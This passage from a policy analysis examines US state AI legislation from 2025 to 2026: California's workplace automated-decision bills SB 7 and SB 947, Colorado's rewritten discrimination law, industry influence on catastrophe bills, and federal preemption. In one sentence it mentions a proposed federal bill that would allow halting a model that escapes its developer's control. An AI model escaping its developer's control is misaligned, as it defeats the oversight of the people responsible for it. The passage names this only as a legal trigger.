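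Senator Jerry McNerney wrote both SB 813 and SB 7, the vetoed bill on automated decisions at work. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan wrote both AB 1405 and AB 1018, a bill on automated decisions in jobs, health care and other areas. At least two of the legislators working on advanced AI were therefore also addressing present harms, although their interest was not enough to keep AB 1018 from stalling in September 2025.

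### The states' laws on work and discrimination

SB 7, the No Robo Bosses Act, would have required employers to tell workers when software helped decide on hiring, promotion, discipline or firing, and to have a person review firings and disciplinary decisions made mainly by software. It passed the Senate 28 to 9 and the Assembly 45 to 17, according to Law360's *Calif. Legislators OK Requiring Oversight Of Workplace AI*. The California Chamber of Commerce led the opposition, joined by retailers and grocers. Their letter focused on the bill's treatment of independent contractors as employees. Lorena Gonzalez, president of the California Federation of Labor Unions, supported the bill.

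California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill regulating AI in employment decisions in October 2025, objecting to its "unfocused notification requirements on any business using even the most innocuous tools". Elletson (2025) reported in *Calif. Gov. Vetoes Regulation Of AI In Employment Decisions* that Newsom agreed unregulated software could harm workers, but wanted a narrower bill and wanted to see first how well forthcoming privacy rules worked. The same day, he signed a law requiring safeguards for children who use companion chatbots.

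A year later, on September 30, 2026, Newsom signed a narrower bill, SB 947, one of 13 AI bills he signed around then, according to TechRadar's *California Governor Gavin Newsom signs 'No Robo Bosses Act'*. From July 1, 2027, an employer may not rely solely on software to discipline or fire someone. If the employer relies on it "primarily", a person must confirm the decision with supporting evidence, and the worker must receive written notice afterward.

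In an example from National Law Review's *California Enacts Two New AI in Employment Bills*, software reads an employee's timecards and reports chronic absenteeism. A reviewer checks the file and finds that the employee was on protected leave, so the employer cannot use the report to fire them. This protects against a common kind of error, but the protection depends partly on the word "primarily". National Law Review's *California’s ‘No Robo Bosses Act’* points out that the statute does not define the word. An employer could claim that the software was only one factor among several.

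Lawmakers left some people out of SB 947 to get Newsom's signature. The bill does not cover hiring, promotion, or independent contractors, and it does not require employers to give notice before they use a system, according to National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*. It would not help someone like Derek Mobley, who alleges that software screened out his job applications.

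Newsom signed other laws on present harms in the same session. AB 1883 bans workplace surveillance tools that use AI to infer employees' emotions or collect data from their nervous systems, with an exception for safety. SB 951 requires employers to disclose in mass layoff notices when automation is a substantial cause, how many people will lose their jobs and which tasks machines will take over. On October 1, 2026, Connecticut began requiring employers to disclose in such notices whether AI was involved, Mills reported. Two more California laws bar clinics from letting AI replace a licensed professional's judgment and education companies from using student data to build AI models, according to PYMNTS's *AI Can’t Fire You in California Without a Human*.

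Colorado had passed a much more ambitious law in 2024, the first comprehensive state law on algorithmic discrimination. It would have required businesses using AI in decisions about jobs, housing, credit, insurance, education or health care to assess its effects and run programs to manage the risk. Sellers would have had duties too. Governor Jared Polis warned as he signed it that it would "create a complex compliance regime", according to R Street Institute's *AI Policy Contagion*, which criticizes such laws. Legislators delayed the law from February to June 2026, then replaced it in May before it took effect.

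Jones Walker's *The Colorado AI Law You Prepared For Is Gone* (2026) lists the requirements Colorado dropped: the duty of reasonable care to prevent discrimination, the risk programs, the yearly impact assessments, and the duty to report discrimination to the attorney general. From January 1, 2027, businesses must instead notify people before a system influences an important decision about them. If the decision goes against them, the business has 30 days to explain the system's role. They can also correct wrong data and, where commercially reasonable, have a person reconsider the decision.

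Colorado's new law is better at helping one person with a mistaken record than at finding discrimination against a group. A rejected tenant may learn that a score that used an old address counted against her, but she will not learn that the same system rejects applicants from her neighborhood twice as often, because nobody has to check. The Trump administration left a similar gap when it dropped group comparisons from the rules for federal agencies, though it also removed the notice requirement, which Colorado kept.

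Enforcement is also weak for now. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, businesses get 60 days to correct some violations, and individuals gain no new right to sue, according to National Law Review's *Colorado Rewrites Its AI Law Before It Takes Effect* (2026). A court order that the state agreed to also keeps the attorney general from starting enforcement while a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI continues. Yet Dennis Dougherty of the state AFL-CIO was among those who saw reasons for optimism in the rewrite, according to Colorado Politics' *Colorado lawmakers advance rewrite of 2024 law to regulate artificial intelligence* (2026). Unions may have preferred a modest law that would take effect, since legislators kept postponing the more ambitious one.

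### Do lawmakers prefer industry-backed bills against disasters?

MIT Technology Review argued in October 2026 that lawmakers pass industry-backed bills against disasters. If this were generally true, bills against disasters would tend to pass, bills on present harms would tend to fail, and industry support would explain the difference.

The first two predictions fit the record poorly. SB 1047, which addressed catastrophic harm, failed. SB 947, the law on workplace surveillance, the layoff notices and Colorado's replacement law all address present harms, and all passed. Congress also passed the Take It Down Act in 2025, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images without consent, including ones made with AI.

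The prediction about industry is more accurate, but it groups together companies with different interests. Technology companies and trade groups opposed both SB 53 and the RAISE Act before they passed, while Anthropic endorsed SB 53. A political fund backed by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, chose as its first target Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act, so it would be odd to call that act industry-backed. Large technology companies did support the Take It Down Act, so their support can also help a law on present harms.

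The catastrophe laws that passed all require little change from the leading developers. Brookings found that SB 53 largely "codifies practices that major companies already claim to follow". A former congressional staffer had told Wei and colleagues that large companies may want such laws because they burden competitors. But SB 53 applies only to developers of the largest models, and its heaviest duties apply only to those with high revenue, so it puts little burden on start-ups. This fits the fear of weak rules among the experts who spoke to Wei and colleagues better than it fits David Sacks's charge of regulatory capture.

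Anthropic's draft federal bill is a clearer example of what MIT Technology Review described. It would let the government block a model only for an imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring at least 50 people or causing $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escapes its developer's control, according to Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted*. Discrimination and working conditions could not justify a halt. Congress had not passed the bill by early December.

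These bills are all well known, but states have introduced hundreds of others. A fair test would classify every AI bill by the harm it addresses, record who supported it, and compare how often each kind passed. If bills on hiring software fail much more often than bills on catastrophe, the magazine's argument could be right in general even though several well-known cases contradict it.

### Cost, the number of firms and federal pressure

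Cost to business explains the content of these laws better than the type of harm does. In three cases, lawmakers passed a cheaper version after the expensive one failed:

- SB 53 followed SB 1047, without the shutdown requirement or the rules on liability.
- SB 947 followed SB 7, without hiring, contractors or advance notice.
- Colorado's 2026 law replaced the 2024 law, without impact assessments or the duty of care.

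CSIS, looking only at catastrophe laws, also concluded that the heaviest proposals failed and the modest ones that resembled existing practice became law. The examples from work and discrimination suggest that this pattern applies more widely. Cost explains Illinois less well, because the state required frontier developers to get outside audits, which are among the more expensive duties.

The number of firms a law binds might matter separately from its total cost. Suppose one law costs each of 10 AI developers $20 million and another costs each of 100,000 employers $2,000. Both cost business $200 million, but the second has opponents in every legislator's district. This fits the coalition against SB 7, which included grocers and retailers, and Newsom's complaint about "any business". It also fits the EU's decision to delay the duties that bind many thousands of organizations but not those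 that bind a few developers.

The number of firms a bill covers probably affects how broad the opposition is, but it does not decide the outcome. Ten companies with $20 million each at stake have a stronger reason to hire lobbyists than a grocer with $2,000 at stake, and a few powerful companies helped stop SB 1047. SB 947 passed even though it binds employers throughout California.

Federal pressure is the easiest of the three to document. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the attorney general to challenge state AI laws that conflicted with his policy and threatened to withhold federal money from states with "onerous" ones. In April 2026 the Justice Department joined xAI's case against Colorado. The department argued that the law forced companies to speak and imposed duties that took race and sex into account, according to Mondaq's *Colorado AI Law In Flux*. The second argument threatens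 discrimination laws far more than catastrophe laws, since a rule on pathogen tests has nothing to do with race or sex.

But federal pressure did not start Colorado's retreat. Polis had expressed doubts in 2024, legislators had already postponed the law, and his working group released its replacement draft in March 2026, a month before the lawsuit. The bill's sponsor, Robert Rodriguez, said the final version was "98%" based on that draft. The lawsuit may have made it harder for him to resist, and it delayed enforcement. Trump's order also threatened states that regulated frontier models, but New York's governor signed the RAISE Act the same month and Illinois passed its law the following year. Federal pressure explains part of what happened in Colorado but little of the general pattern.

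That could change if Congress acts. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators in September 2026 wanted a bill that would give AI companies a duty of care and let the government block unsafe models, but that their draft would also have overridden state AI laws. If an override covered every kind of AI law, a federal statute about dangerous models could cancel state protections for job applicants and tenants without replacing them. Attention to catastrophe would then have directly reduced protection from present harms, even if it hadn't distracted anyone from them.

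The November elections made a broad override less likely. Democrats won majorities in both chambers but will still face a president who resists regulation, according to the Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) reported in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Representative Lori Trahan was reworking a House bill on frontier AI so that it would override only state laws less strict than the bill itself. Democrats were also working on both kinds of harm. Grande (2026) reported in *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* that on October 7 one House member proposed making it easier for people harmed by AI to sue its developers, and the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee published a plan for "catastrophic" risks. The House proposal could matter more to a rejected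 tenant than anything in Colorado's new law, depending on which injuries it covers.
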